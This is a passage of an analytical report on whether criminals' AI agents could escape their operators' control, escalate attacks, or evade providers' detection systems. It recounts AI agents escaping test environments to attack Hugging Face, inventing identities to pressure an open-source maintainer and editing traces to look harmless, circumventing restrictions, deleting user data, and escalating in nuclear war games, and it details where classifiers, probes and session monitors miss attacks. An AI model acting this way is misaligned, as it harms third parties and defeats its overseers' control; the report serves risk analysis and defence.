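These levels describe outcomes, so they don't depend on whether the operator could switch the agent off. An agent that did as much damage as the NotPetya worm against its operator's wishes would be a bounded loss of control. Nothing criminals' agents are known to have done comes close to a strict loss of control. The practical worry for criminals and their victims is a deviation that grows because nobody interrupts it.

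### How an operator loses control

Robert Morris lost control of his worm in 1988 because it copied itself too often onto computers it had already infected. According to the appeals court's 1991 opinion, the worm checked whether each computer it reached already had a copy. Morris feared that administrators would set their machines to falsely report one, so he had the worm install itself anyway every seventh time a computer reported a copy. He underestimated how often each computer would be checked, so copies accumulated and many machines crashed under the load.

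Within a day the worm had infected thousands of computers, about a tenth of the internet at the time. Morris and a friend sent an anonymous message explaining how to kill it, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late.

The worm did exactly what Morris had written. An AI agent can also surprise its operator through misalignment, meaning it pursues the goal in a way he doesn't want. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety document for the company's GPT-5.6 models, describes a user who allowed the largest model, Sol, to delete three virtual machines (simulated computers). Sol couldn't find them, so it picked three others without asking, shut down the programs running on them and removed working files. A criminal's agent that made the same substitution before encrypting a network would lock the wrong computers. Sol stopped when the user objected, but an agent running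 unsupervised would have nobody there to object.

Criminals can also lose control of an agent through sabotage. An agent acts on the text it reads, so a victim or a rival gang can try to redirect it by leaving instructions where it will find them. JADEPUFFER's agent responded to planted text, though Clark didn't reveal how it responded.

Newer models resist planted instructions much better. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the share of queries in which the model withstood them rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. If an agent read fifty texts containing such instructions, and each had an independent chance of working, at least one would succeed about 85% of the time at the older rate and 10% at the newer one. OpenAI used its strongest automated attacker for this test, so most text an agent encounters should be less dangerous. But criminals who use older or weaker models may be easier to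 sabotage than OpenAI's customers.

The last cause is a failure that spreads from one agent to another. The Morris worm's copies each behaved as designed, and the harm came from their number. AI agents can also pass on mistakes. If one agent in the Artex cryptocurrency campaign reported a theft that hadn't happened, another could have planned its next steps around money that didn't exist. An operator who reads only the final summary would have trouble finding where the error began.

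### Three incidents at lawful organisations

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, set agents a hacking challenge on simulated networks in July 2026. It ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions the agents took outside the scope of the test, in 10 of the runs.

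Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions, in nine of the 43 runs in which AISI used it, or about one in five. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. The five other models never went out of scope in their 44 runs. These numbers are small, but they suggest that the choice of model makes a large difference.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to pressure a maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new name. The maintainer refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but it says that in several cases the agent nearly succeeded.

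One agent also left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and instructions for reusing accounts it had created. Later agents found and used these. Although AISI had started each run separately, the agents became a small cooperating group that nobody had designed.

The agents did all this to solve the challenge. In some runs, faulty instructions led an agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules, but agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had what they needed. Nobody had told them not to deceive real people, because AISI hadn't realised that models with alignment training needed to be told. It is unclear when the agents understood that they were dealing with the real world.

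The behaviour began on 25 July, and AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on the 28th. Staff ended every run within an hour of the alert. For up to three days, AISI could not direct or correct its agents because it didn't know what they were doing, but it never lost the ability to stop them.

OpenAI's incident that month went further because its agents broke into another company. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* (Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien) calls it the first publicly disclosed and verified case in which AI models compromised an uninvolved third party's systems by themselves from start to finish. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of Sol and a more capable unreleased model, with reduced safeguards, in an environment that was supposed to have no direct internet access.

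The models began to escape around 9 July. They inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, had the answers to the test, and they attacked it from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack. OpenAI found evidence of the escape on 18 or 19 July, at least five days after the attack ended.

OpenAI's response is an example of what regaining control can involve. According to the Astra card, the company tightened controls on training and testing. For Astra, it added monitoring that alerts staff who can stop the work, and it paused any work that didn't meet the new requirements.

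Anthropic disclosed a wider set of incidents in October 2026. During tests and internal use, Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some US government sites. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Fortune reported that in one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's smaller models, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

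All three incidents are deviations on Apollo's scale. The break-in at Hugging Face is the most serious, but the company contained it within days.

### How often does an agent go too far?

Ordinary users have also lost data to agents that went beyond their instructions. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* describes a user whose coding agent cleared a company's live database after it "mistakenly ran destructive integration tests". Another user, the investor Matt Shumer, said Sol had deleted almost all the files on his Mac.

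OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux said the deletions most commonly happened when users had given the agent full access and switched off its protections, and the agent confused a temporary folder with the one that holds the user's own files (quoted in Willison, 2026).

These reports don't show how common such mistakes are, but OpenAI had tried to estimate this before the release. It took internal coding sessions, cut each one off partway and had Sol and its predecessor, GPT-5.5, continue them in a simulation. An automated monitor then graded the last turn for misaligned behaviour on a scale from 0 to 4. Severity 3 covers behaviour that a reasonable user probably wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval.

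*The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026) reports destructive behaviour rates of 0.019% for Sol and 0.003% for GPT-5.5. Other kinds of serious misbehaviour were much more common. The blogger thezvi reads OpenAI's chart as showing that Sol circumvented restrictions at severity 3 about 0.25% of the time (*GPT-5.6*).

OpenAI's description suggests that the rate is measured per turn, which normally means everything an agent does between receiving a message and replying. A turn may contain one command or several hundred. Vaughan instead applies the rate to each of the thousands of actions that a heavy user's agent might take in a day, and concludes that a destructive event is inevitable within a working week. If the rate is per turn, someone who gives Sol fifty tasks a day has only about a 5% chance of a destructive event over five days.

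If *r* is the rate per turn and the turns are independent, the chance of at least one such event in *n* turns is

*1 − (1 − r)ⁿ*

Here is what that gives for 1,200 turns, which would be one for each website in the hacker's campaign, and for 10,000:

| Behaviour at severity 3 | Rate per turn | Chance in 1,200 turns | Chance in 10,000 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive action, GPT-5.5 | 0.003% | 4% | 26% |
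| Destructive action, Sol | 0.019% | 20% | 85% |
| Circumventing restrictions, Sol | about 0.25% | 95% | almost 100% |

A rate that sounds negligible for one task therefore becomes a serious risk at scale. But the turns in a criminal campaign wouldn't be independent, since an agent that makes an error with one victim will probably repeat it with the next. Sol's rate implies an average of 1.9 destructive events in 10,000 turns. If those events always came in batches of ten, the chance of having any would fall from 85% to about 17%, but an operator hit by a batch would wreck ten networks instead of one.

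The estimate could also be too low for an unattended attack, because a turn that lasts all night gives an agent more chances to go wrong than a request to fix one file. OpenAI adds that the misbehaviour can be more pronounced when the instructions emphasise persistence, and a criminal who leaves an agent running overnight has good reason to write such instructions.

But these were coding tasks inside one company, and the simulation was imperfect. When OpenAI had a model pick the real session out of a pair, it chose the simulated one 42% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the simulations were perfect. OpenAI says the results are more useful for judging risk inside the company than for measuring safety elsewhere.

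GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, received about half as many of the more serious flags as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. If destructive actions also halved, the 85% would fall to about 61%.

The LessWrong post *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* argues that this improvement may not be general. In one test with a planted temptation, Sol misbehaved 55.4% of the time and Astra never did, but in realistic work settings the gap was only two- or threefold. Less serious flags were almost exactly as common as before. The post takes this as evidence that OpenAI trained away particular failures without fixing their underlying cause. This suspicion is reasonable, but halving the rate still spares some users from losing files, whatever the reason for the drop.

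### Would it be the same for a criminal?

The lawful incidents happened under unusual conditions, and AISI points out that customers can't buy the models in the form it tested. But AISI chose those conditions to reflect what a capable human attacker could do, and in some respects they resemble an extortionist's campaign more than a company's use of an agent to sort invoices. A criminal also gives his agent internet access, looks for ways around the provider's filters, and is unlikely to forbid it to deceive strangers. If he names one well-defended victim, the agent may face a task as close to impossible as AISI's faulty challenge.

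A stronger reason for doubt is that many criminals will have less capable models than Mythos 5, which was responsible for nearly all of AISI's incidents. A weaker agent might never invent people to put pressure on a maintainer, but it could still delete the wrong folder.

AISI turned off the separate filters that screen for misuse but left each model's own training in place. A criminal who runs an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify, can also try to remove its trained refusals. This might make the agent worse at respecting its operator's limits, but none of these tests measured that.

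Some of what counts as loss of control in a laboratory wouldn't bother a criminal. OpenAI never wanted its models to break into Hugging Face, but an extortionist whose agent broke into an extra company might demand a ransom from that company too. He would be more worried if the agent attacked a target in his own country, spent his money or revealed his identity.

A criminal is also less likely to notice that his agents are out of control. OpenAI has a security team and still took more than a week to find evidence of the escape, and Anthropic's false tip went undetected or unreported for two months. A criminal who checks on his agents every few days may not know that something has gone wrong until he sees it in the news, and it may not be reported.

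Once AISI understood what had happened, it told GitHub, the platform that hosted the open-source project. GitHub helped remove what the agents had left behind and notify the people they had contacted. OpenAI's president offered Shumer help. A criminal can't easily ask a platform to clean up after his agent, or ask the provider why the agent misbehaved, though he could send the victim an anonymous warning, as Morris tried to do.

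Some protections that work for lawful users would do little for a criminal's victims. Vaughan advises people to match an agent's permissions to what they could bear to lose, which makes sense for a programmer whose own files are at risk. A criminal can follow the same advice by running his agent on a rented server that holds nothing of his, while letting it do anything on other people's systems. Apollo recommends giving an agent only the permissions its task requires, but an extortion agent's task could require administrator access to a victim's entire network.

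He also couldn't simply have a second AI model check the first. Vaughan describes an automatic reviewer that OpenAI offers for its coding agent. The reviewer reportedly catches 96.1% of malicious behaviour, but in April 2026 it approved deleting a user's whole project because the coding agent had wrongly decided that a rewrite was finished. It was better at recognising dangerous commands than at judging whether the job was done. A criminal would need a reviewer that allows extortion but still catches such mistakes.

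Criminals' agents seem at least as likely to deviate as lawful operators' agents running on similar models, and the deviations would probably last longer. This evidence is a weaker basis for predicting that any loss of control would stay limited. The lawful incidents stayed small partly because outsiders caught them. Hugging Face stopped one attack, and a sceptical maintainer refused the malicious code. Those defences would work equally well against a criminal's agent, but they depend on the victim being alert, and agents that attack whoever is easiest to reach will often find victims who are not.

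### Could an abandoned agent keep itself going?

If an operator is arrested, loses his password or gets bored, his agents could keep working for a while without him. At about $4 in model costs per attempted break-in, an account with $1,000 left would pay for about 250 more attempts. If the operator was using stolen AI access, the agents could continue until the customer it was stolen from noticed the bill.

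To last for months, an agent would have to find computers to run on and a model to do its reasoning, and either pay for both or steal them. It would also have to coordinate any copies of itself, avoid removal, and recover whenever a password changed or a server failed. Above all, it would need a goal that is never finished, such as making as much money as possible, because an agent told to steal one company's data stops once it marks the task as complete.

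Earning money may not be the hardest part for an agent that has to support itself. The hacker's agents spent about $50 per breach on models. If one victim in a thousand paid $50,000, that would cover the models but not the servers. Cryptocurrency would let an agent receive the money without a bank account. But the agents in the Artex cryptocurrency campaign earned nothing, and JADEPUFFER's note listed a wallet that probably belonged to a stranger. An agent that had to cover its own costs couldn't keep running for long with either problem.

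Evidence has advanced fastest on whether AI agents can copy themselves. Guan and colleagues' experimental worm spread across most of a small isolated network in a week, which is strong evidence that agents can copy themselves without help. But the experiment doesn't show whether such a worm could sustain itself on the open internet while companies and police were trying to remove it.

Defenders can eliminate a population of agents without catching every copy at once, as long as they remove copies faster than the agents replace them. Epidemiologists make a similar comparison for a disease. Suppose each copy creates a new one every ten days on average. If defenders remove a typical copy after five days, it leaves an average of half a new copy, and the population dies out. If they take twenty days, it leaves two, and the population grows until it runs out of machines it can infect.

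Cutting off an agent's account or server will usually stop it if the agent relies on a provider's model. When the provider closes an account, every copy of the agent that uses it loses access to the model at once, however many machines the copies run on. To keep going, the agents would need a supply of new accounts, and each one would give the provider another chance to notice them.

The reply is weaker for an agent that carries an open-weight model with it, because no single account controls all the copies. Someone has to find each machine, and its owner may not know that anything is wrong. But the most capable models need expensive computers whose owners tend to notice when somebody else is using them. Models that can run unnoticed on an ordinary office machine are less able to do the other things the agent must do to survive.

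The agents in the July incidents don't seem to have been trying to survive. OpenAI's models left their test environment to look for answers. AISI's agents explored their surroundings, but none tried to break out or attack the institute's systems. Still, the accounts and instructions that one AISI agent left behind were useful to later agents. An abandoned criminal agent could also leave things behind, such as stolen passwords or a way back into a victim's network, that would still work after its last server had shut down.

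## Could an unattended attack escalate further than anyone intended?

An unattended attack could do far more damage than its operator wanted, but people directed the attacks in the most serious cases on record. In 2021, for example, criminals who were after money set off fuel shortages in the eastern United States. Agents could cause unintended harm of this kind more often. There is much less reason to think that a criminal's agent would start a war.

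Unintended escalation is a rise in the severity or political weight of an attack that the operator didn't choose. It can take three forms:

- Theft or extortion turns into destruction. JADEPUFFER's agent may be an example, since it went on to delete whole databases.
- A crime hits a system of national importance, such as a pipeline or a water supply. Human criminals have done this. An AI model has tried to reach such a system when its operator apparently had no plan to, and it failed.
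- A government mistakes a crime for another state's act. American officials seriously considered this explanation for a series of break-ins in 1998. There is no known case involving an AI agent.

### The Colonial Pipeline attack

Colonial's pipeline carries nearly half of the fuel that the East Coast uses. An employee found a ransom note shortly before 5 a.m. on 7 May 2021. In *Testimony of Joseph Blount* (2021), the company's chief executive told Congress that the ransomware had encrypted office systems. Staff didn't know whether it had also reached the separate network that controls the pipeline, so by 6:10 they had shut down all 5,500 miles of pipeline.

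The Colonial Pipeline shutdown lasted six days, and panic buying made the fuel shortages worse. Colonial paid a $4.4 million ransom, according to *Colonial Pipeline CEO will testify before the Senate on ransomware hack* (Tucker and Fox, 2021).

The ransomware came from DarkSide, a gang that licensed it to affiliates. Three days after the attack, DarkSide said that "our goal is to make money, and not creating problems for society". It promised to check each company that its affiliates wanted to encrypt, which suggests that an affiliate had chosen Colonial. Croft (2021), in *Ransomware gangs show their growing reach after U.S. pipeline is shut down*, quotes the fraud analyst Andrei Barysevich, who thought the attackers probably hadn't understood what Colonial did.

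The American government treated the attack as a national emergency and a diplomatic problem. In the White House's *Remarks by President Biden on the Colonial Pipeline Incident* (2021), Biden described relaxing the rules on truck drivers' hours, shipping and fuel standards to get more fuel to the affected states. He said the criminals probably lived in Russia, but he didn't believe the Russian government was involved. He also said his administration had been in direct contact with Moscow. When a reporter asked, he said he wasn't ruling out a retaliatory cyberattack on the criminals.

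The next day, DarkSide said it was going out of business because it had lost access to some of its servers, as Reuters reported in *Ransomware gangs disrupted by response to Colonial Pipeline hack* (2021). Diplomacy over the attack continued, and it reached a presidential summit in Geneva on 16 June, less than six weeks after the attack on the company's office computers. Biden asked Vladimir Putin to imagine criminals in Florida or Maine attacking the pipelines from Russia's oil fields. He wanted critical infrastructure to be off limits, according to S&P Global's *Biden tells Putin to keep cyberattacks off energy, critical facilities* (2021).

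### Where a checkpoint could have helped

The best chance to prevent this came before the encryption, when somebody could have looked up the company. But a human affiliate was already in a position to do that, and he either didn't look, didn't understand what a shutdown would mean, or didn't care.

DarkSide's promised check would have brought in a second person with more to lose, because the attack drew police attention to the gang as well as the affiliate. But that person would still have had to foresee that encrypting office computers would stop a pipeline. A simple rule against touching industrial controls might not have helped, since Colonial shut the pipeline down without knowing whether the ransomware had reached those controls.

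A checkpoint after the encryption would have come too late to prevent the shutdown, which was complete little more than an hour after the employee found the ransom note. Even if the attackers had sent a free decryption key that morning, fuel deliveries might not have resumed at once, because Colonial first had to make sure that its control network was clean.

Other gangs added checks that month. REvil and Avaddon barred their affiliates from attacking governments, hospitals, schools and charities, and required them to get approval for each target, according to iTnews' *DarkSide ransomware crims quit as Colonial Pipeline attack backfires*. REvil said it would give victims a free decryption key if an affiliate broke the rules, as The Record reported in *Darkside ransomware gang says it lost control of its servers & money*. The security firm Intel 471, quoted in Krebs on Security's *DarkSide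 Ransomware Gang Quits After Servers, Bitcoin Stash Seized* (2021), thought the gangs were probably trying to escape attention and had not changed their attitudes.

About two weeks later, an attack that the FBI attributed to REvil disrupted JBS, one of the largest beef suppliers in the United States. Food companies weren't on the forbidden list. Either REvil had approved the target or its new check had failed, so the human checkpoint did not prevent a second attack of national importance.

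### Why agents could make such accidents more common

The simplest reason is the number of attacks. Suppose that one victim in 2,000 is as important as Colonial Pipeline, and that nobody checks for such victims. A human crew that breaks into 20 companies a year would hit one about once a century. An operator whose agents break into 1,000 companies a year would hit one about every two years. The one-in-2,000 rate is invented, but one hacker's agents have already breached about 100 companies in a few weeks.

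Agents may also choose targets without political judgement. A language model can probably describe what Colonial Pipeline does, and could have alerted DarkSide's affiliate to the risk of attacking it if he had asked. But an agent that identifies a system as important might treat that as a reason to attack.

Something like this happened in Mexico in January 2026, when an unknown attacker broke into the office network of a water utility serving the Monterrey area and told Claude to explore it. According to *AI in the Breach*, an analysis by the industrial security firm Dragos, Claude found a server connected to the utility's industrial systems, judged it a valuable target and tried unsuccessfully to log in. Dragos found that the attacker had not previously aimed to reach industrial systems.

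This is the best evidence that an AI model can steer an ordinary intrusion towards critical infrastructure, but it doesn't show an unattended escalation. The attacker was giving Claude instructions during the operation and may have approved the attempt. Even a successful login might not have caused any disruption. Dragos says it hasn't observed attackers using autonomous AI to disrupt infrastructure.

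Automated defences could leave people less time to think. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a commercial system whose agents help resolve many incidents within seconds. It also finds few ways to prevent escalation when several agents keep adapting to one another. According to *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, automated defences often have no real-time human override because they are meant to act quickly.

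An automated defender on a pipeline's network could detect an intruder and shut the pipeline down on weaker evidence than Colonial's staff had. The intruding agent, about to lose its access, could then encrypt everything it can still reach. All of this could happen while both operators are asleep, without either having chosen it. No public case looks like this, though, and a defender that acts only on its owner's network wouldn't by itself draw in another country. Humans can also overreact quickly. Colonial's staff took only about fifteen minutes to shut the pipeline down once they started.

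### When a government suspects the wrong culprit

In February 1998, intruders broke into at least 11 American military computer systems while the United States was sending troops to the Persian Gulf for a possible attack on Iraq. The National Security Archive (2023) reports that investigators traced part of the route to an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates, one of the few gateways into Iraq. The route and the timing made officials ask whether Iraq was behind the break-ins, which they called Solar Sunrise.

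The intruders were two teenagers in California, guided by a slightly older one in Israel. John Hamre, the deputy defence secretary, said officials were convinced after about a week that it was probably hackers, but the foreign connection kept them from being sure (*Hamre Acts to Hamper Hackers*, DVIDS, the American military's news service). The investigation took three weeks. The suspicion of Iraq was dangerous, but nobody retaliated, so the case is not an example of escalation.

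The teenagers at least knew they were breaking into military computers. An operator who leaves his agent alone may not know that it has entered one, or that it did so during a crisis, in which case he can't call it off or warn anyone.

Shared tools make it harder to tell who is responsible. Criminals and a China-linked espionage group have both used Artex, so traces of it on a network don't show which kind of attacker was there. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) argues that confident attribution could become impossible. That seems too strong for the attacks known so far, since agents also leave logs.

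A government can also make the opposite mistake and treat a state's hackers as ordinary criminals. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* describes an August 2026 presidential memorandum that lets authorised American companies act against foreign cybercriminals under government control. The companies may treat a group as criminal if intelligence agencies can't clearly show that it is connected to a foreign government. The memorandum forbids operations likely to kill or seriously injure people, or to amount to a use of force, but a company could still attack a foreign state's operation without knowing it.

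### The nuclear scenario

In the most alarming scenario, an agent accidentally reaches nuclear command systems. Armed forces increasingly run conventional and nuclear operations over the same satellites and networks, so an agent sent to disrupt conventional forces could end up in a shared system. A government that found it there during a crisis might misread the intrusion as preparation for a strike meant to disarm it.

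The main problem is how little time there would be to investigate. A Russian missile would take about 25 minutes to reach the United States, so leaders who feared an attack might have to decide how to respond before anyone could establish that an intrusion into a military system was an accident. AI agents could make such accidents more likely by making attacks on these systems cheaper and harder to predict.

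All of this is conjecture, and it concerns states more than criminals. States have reasons to attack one another's armed forces, whereas an extortionist would rather find a company that pays. Dubber and Lazar (2025) make a similar distinction in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*. They expect states to design agents to attack electricity, fuel and water supplies, because threatening such attacks gives a state leverage over its rivals.

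The main risk of escalation is that a criminal's agent strays into a military network at a tense moment and a government blames a rival. The agent's operator would know less than an intelligence service about which systems to avoid. But American commanders have judged the cyber threat to their current nuclear command systems to be fairly small, partly because much of the equipment is old and poorly connected. Modernisation could weaken that protection.

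### Why cyberattacks rarely lead to war

Decades of hacking between rival states have seldom led to serious escalation. No country treated the NotPetya attack, even with the damage it did, as grounds for war. Governments know how much an armed conflict would hurt them, and they usually have time to talk first. Within a week of the Colonial Pipeline attack, President Biden said publicly that he didn't think the Russian government was responsible.

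This record is reassuring about war, but it comes from years in which people ran most attacks and chose most of the targets. Communication can also break down. In November 2024 the Kremlin said its crisis hotline with Washington was not in use.

The record is less reassuring about the risk of another attack like the one on Colonial Pipeline. Restraint between governments affects what happens after the fuel stops flowing, but it doesn't prevent a careless criminal's agent from breaking into a pipeline company.

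### Language models in simulated crises

To test whether language models escalate conflicts, researchers have given them the role of a national leader or adviser. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues put five models in charge of invented countries. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five escalated at first, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. A 2025 study of 12 newer models had similar results, including nuclear strikes that went against a supervisor's orders.

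In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Claude Sonnet 4 used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini 3 Flash in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when losing. Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behavior the most. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one.

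Payne also built in random accidents that replaced a model's choice with something more severe. The other side saw only the action and couldn't tell it was unintended. Full-scale nuclear war was rare, but in two of the three times a model reached it, an accident had pushed an already extreme choice to the top of the scale.

A larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), collected about 380,000 answers from eight models and found much more restraint. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, though they recommended threatening to use them in 8–22% of answers. The format may explain much of the difference from Payne's results. Jensen and colleagues asked for a single recommendation from a short list, whereas Payne's models had to win a long contest against an opponent.

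Both studies are weak evidence about crime. Their simulations put models in command of armies, with nuclear strikes among the options. They didn't test whether an extortionist's agent would delete a database or enter another company's network. The models tested are also older than the best ones now available.

Payne's result on deadlines might also apply to extortion agents, because an operator could give his agent until morning to get paid. Testing such agents on a closed network, with and without a deadline, would provide far better evidence.

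The simulations are more relevant to the governments that have to respond. Jensen and colleagues oppose letting models make nuclear decisions, but note that models may still shape the information that reaches decision-makers. When they asked a model the same escalation question five times, it gave the same answer all five times in only 43% of cases. An official who asked a model how to respond to an intrusion could therefore get different advice by asking again.

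## Can providers detect a long unsupervised attack?

Providers have detected several long attacks by AI agents, but often only after the agents had broken into their victims' networks. One campaign that used Claude in 2026 ran for a month, while some breaches took only two or three hours. An agent has to query its model before each new step, so the provider has plenty of evidence. But it is hard to tell a few criminals apart from millions of other customers, some of whom are paid to break into computers with the owners' permission.

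### What a provider can see

An agent's requests include a record of what it has done so far, and the replies contain its next tool calls, such as commands to run. In principle, a provider can therefore follow an attack almost step by step. The provider also knows when each request arrived, which account sent it and how the customer paid.

Account details can link a customer to crimes seen elsewhere. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a group of banned ChatGPT accounts, at least one of which was registered to an email address that reportedly also sent phishing messages. But if the operator is using a stolen API key, the account details belong to someone else.

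A provider can't see whether the target's owner has agreed to the attack. Companies pay professional testers to break into their networks, and a tester's agent may run the same commands as an extortionist's. The people behind GTG-1002, the Chinese espionage campaign of 2025, claimed to work for legitimate security firms. Anthropic now has a programme to verify customers who do defensive security work, but confirming that someone is a professional tester doesn't prove that a particular company hired them.

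A provider also can't see other providers' logs. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform and that an operator may use different AI models at different stages. Each company may then have only part of the evidence, and that part may look harmless on its own.

### From single messages to human investigators

The quickest layer of detection is a set of classifiers, separate models that score each exchange for signs of misuse. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes running several at once during a conversation, each to detect a different kind of harm.

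A reply can look harmless on its own but not alongside the request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes a system that scores the two together. To save money, the system screens all traffic cheaply and sends only suspicious exchanges to a more expensive classifier. It flagged 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for an earlier system. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found one method that got the model to answer all eight test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would.

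Those questions were about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and hacking is probably harder to police. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that harmful hacking requests closely resemble valuable defensive work and somewhat resemble ordinary programming.

The next layer uses probes to monitor the model's internal activity. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier trained to recognise patterns in those numbers that tend to accompany harmful requests. The model computes the activations anyway, so a probe adds very little computation. Google has deployed such probes in Gemini, its main family of models.

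Kramár and colleagues compared their selected probe with a full language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they had instructed to look for misuse:

| Type of error | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary coding prompts | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms on honest security questions | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| False alarms on honest security conversations | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Missed attacks in short prompts | 8.6% | 8.6% |
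| Missed attacks in very long prompts | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Missed attacks that built up over a conversation | 26.3% | 13.5% |

The probe did well on long prompts but missed a quarter of the attacks that became malicious gradually, which is more worrying for detecting a long campaign. A combined system uses the probe for clear cases and passes uncertain ones to the larger model. When it passed on about 8% of cases, it made fewer errors than either alone, though the margins of error were wide.

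Both methods raised far more false alarms about honest security work than about ordinary coding, partly by design. In setting the probe's threshold, Kramár and colleagues counted a false alarm on an ordinary prompt as ten times as bad as a missed attack, but one on an honest security question as less than half as bad. This weighting makes sense for a company whose customers mostly aren't security professionals, but it is hard on those who are. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a law firm's briefing, reports that legitimate security professionals set off the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable model during routine work.

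Session review, the layer after probes, looks for harm that is visible only across many exchanges. In *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a customer who asks Claude to click a button on a website. A single click won't show whether he is testing the site or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks.

The system Anthropic described in February 2025 first has a model summarise each exchange in a few hundred tokens (short pieces of text). It then summarises hundreds of those summaries, usually from one user, and assigns a level of harm. The result cites the most relevant exchanges so that a human reviewer can check them along with a random sample.

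Reviewers found 96% of the first-stage summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to judge harm. These figures don't measure what share of harmful users the system finds. Apart from known testers, the worst behaviour the system had found by then was some advertising spam, so it had not yet encountered a real intrusion.

Providers also look for links between accounts, because one operation may use several. Shared payment details, devices or internet addresses can connect them, although unrelated customers may also share an internet address.

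Human investigators do the slowest work. They decide whether a suspicious pattern is a crime, try to identify the operator, ban accounts and contact victims. They can also use information that no classifier has. For example, Anthropic first identified a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from outside researchers.

Any of these layers can be missing. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters were off for eleven months, though that lapse concerned biology rather than hacking.

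### Why length cuts both ways

A long attack gives a provider more chances to notice it. If each step of an attack has a 1% chance of setting off an alarm, a 500-step attack has a 99% chance of setting off at least one. But lawful agents also take many steps. If each of their steps has a 0.1% chance of setting off a false alarm, a lawful agent that takes 500 steps has a 39% chance of setting off at least one.

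Counting alarms works better than reacting to the first one. If the provider investigates only sessions with three or more alarms, it catches 88% of the attacks and wrongly investigates 1.4% of the honest sessions. This calculation assumes that alarms are independent, which is unrealistic for a professional tester whose agent does suspicious-looking things all day and will reach three alarms almost as quickly as a criminal's.

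Anthropic says that in the GTG-1002 case, each task the operators gave Claude looked legitimate on its own, but the sustained activity eventually triggered detection.

A lack of human approval is weak evidence of an attack, because lawful coding agents also run unattended for hours. Claude Code now approves routine actions automatically by default. Anthropic says that in securing its own agents, its engineers have put the most effort into restricting what the agents can reach, rather than supervising what they do. Speed is not much better evidence, because an honest customer running many agents at once can send requests as fast as GTG-1002 did.

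### A hundred attacks in ten million sessions

Even a very accurate detector raises mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a provider handles 10 million sessions, of which 100 are malicious. Its detector catches 95% of the malicious sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. It finds 95 malicious sessions and raises about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real.

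If *b* is the share of sessions that are malicious, *c* the share of those that the detector catches and *f* its false-alarm rate, then the share of alarms that are real is

*bc ÷ (bc + (1 − b)f)*

Here *b* is only one in 100,000, so the false alarms swamp the real ones even though *f* is tiny.

A second, independent check that keeps 90% of the real alarms and 1% of the false ones would leave about 86 attacks and 100 false alarms, so nearly half the alarms would be real. At ten minutes per alarm, the investigation workload would fall from about 1,700 hours to 31, but the two checks together would miss 14 attacks, compared with five with the first alone.

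The second check works this well only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 false alarms come from authorised testers, and the second check wrongly keeps half of those because it has no access to the testers' contracts either. About 1,080 false alarms then remain, and only 7% of the remaining alarms are real. A second model that reads the same messages may therefore add less than a different kind of evidence, such as a payment record or a call from a victim.

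The hypothetical false-alarm rate of 0.1% would also be hard to achieve. At the Gemini probe's rate of 0.7% on ordinary coding prompts, 10 million single-prompt sessions would produce about 70,000 false alarms. Cunningham and colleagues' system, at 0.05%, would produce about 5,000. Both rates are per prompt or exchange, and an agent's session may contain hundreds.

### Harm spread over many harmless-looking steps

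In 2026 research, detectors caught many more attacks when they combined evidence from separate sessions. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) starts with expert-written lists, each naming the components that one kind of attack needs. After each of a user's sessions, a language model reads the assistant's output and ticks off any components the assistant supplied. The ticks are permanent, so harmless sessions in between don't dilute the evidence. The system flags the user once it has ticked enough components on any one list.

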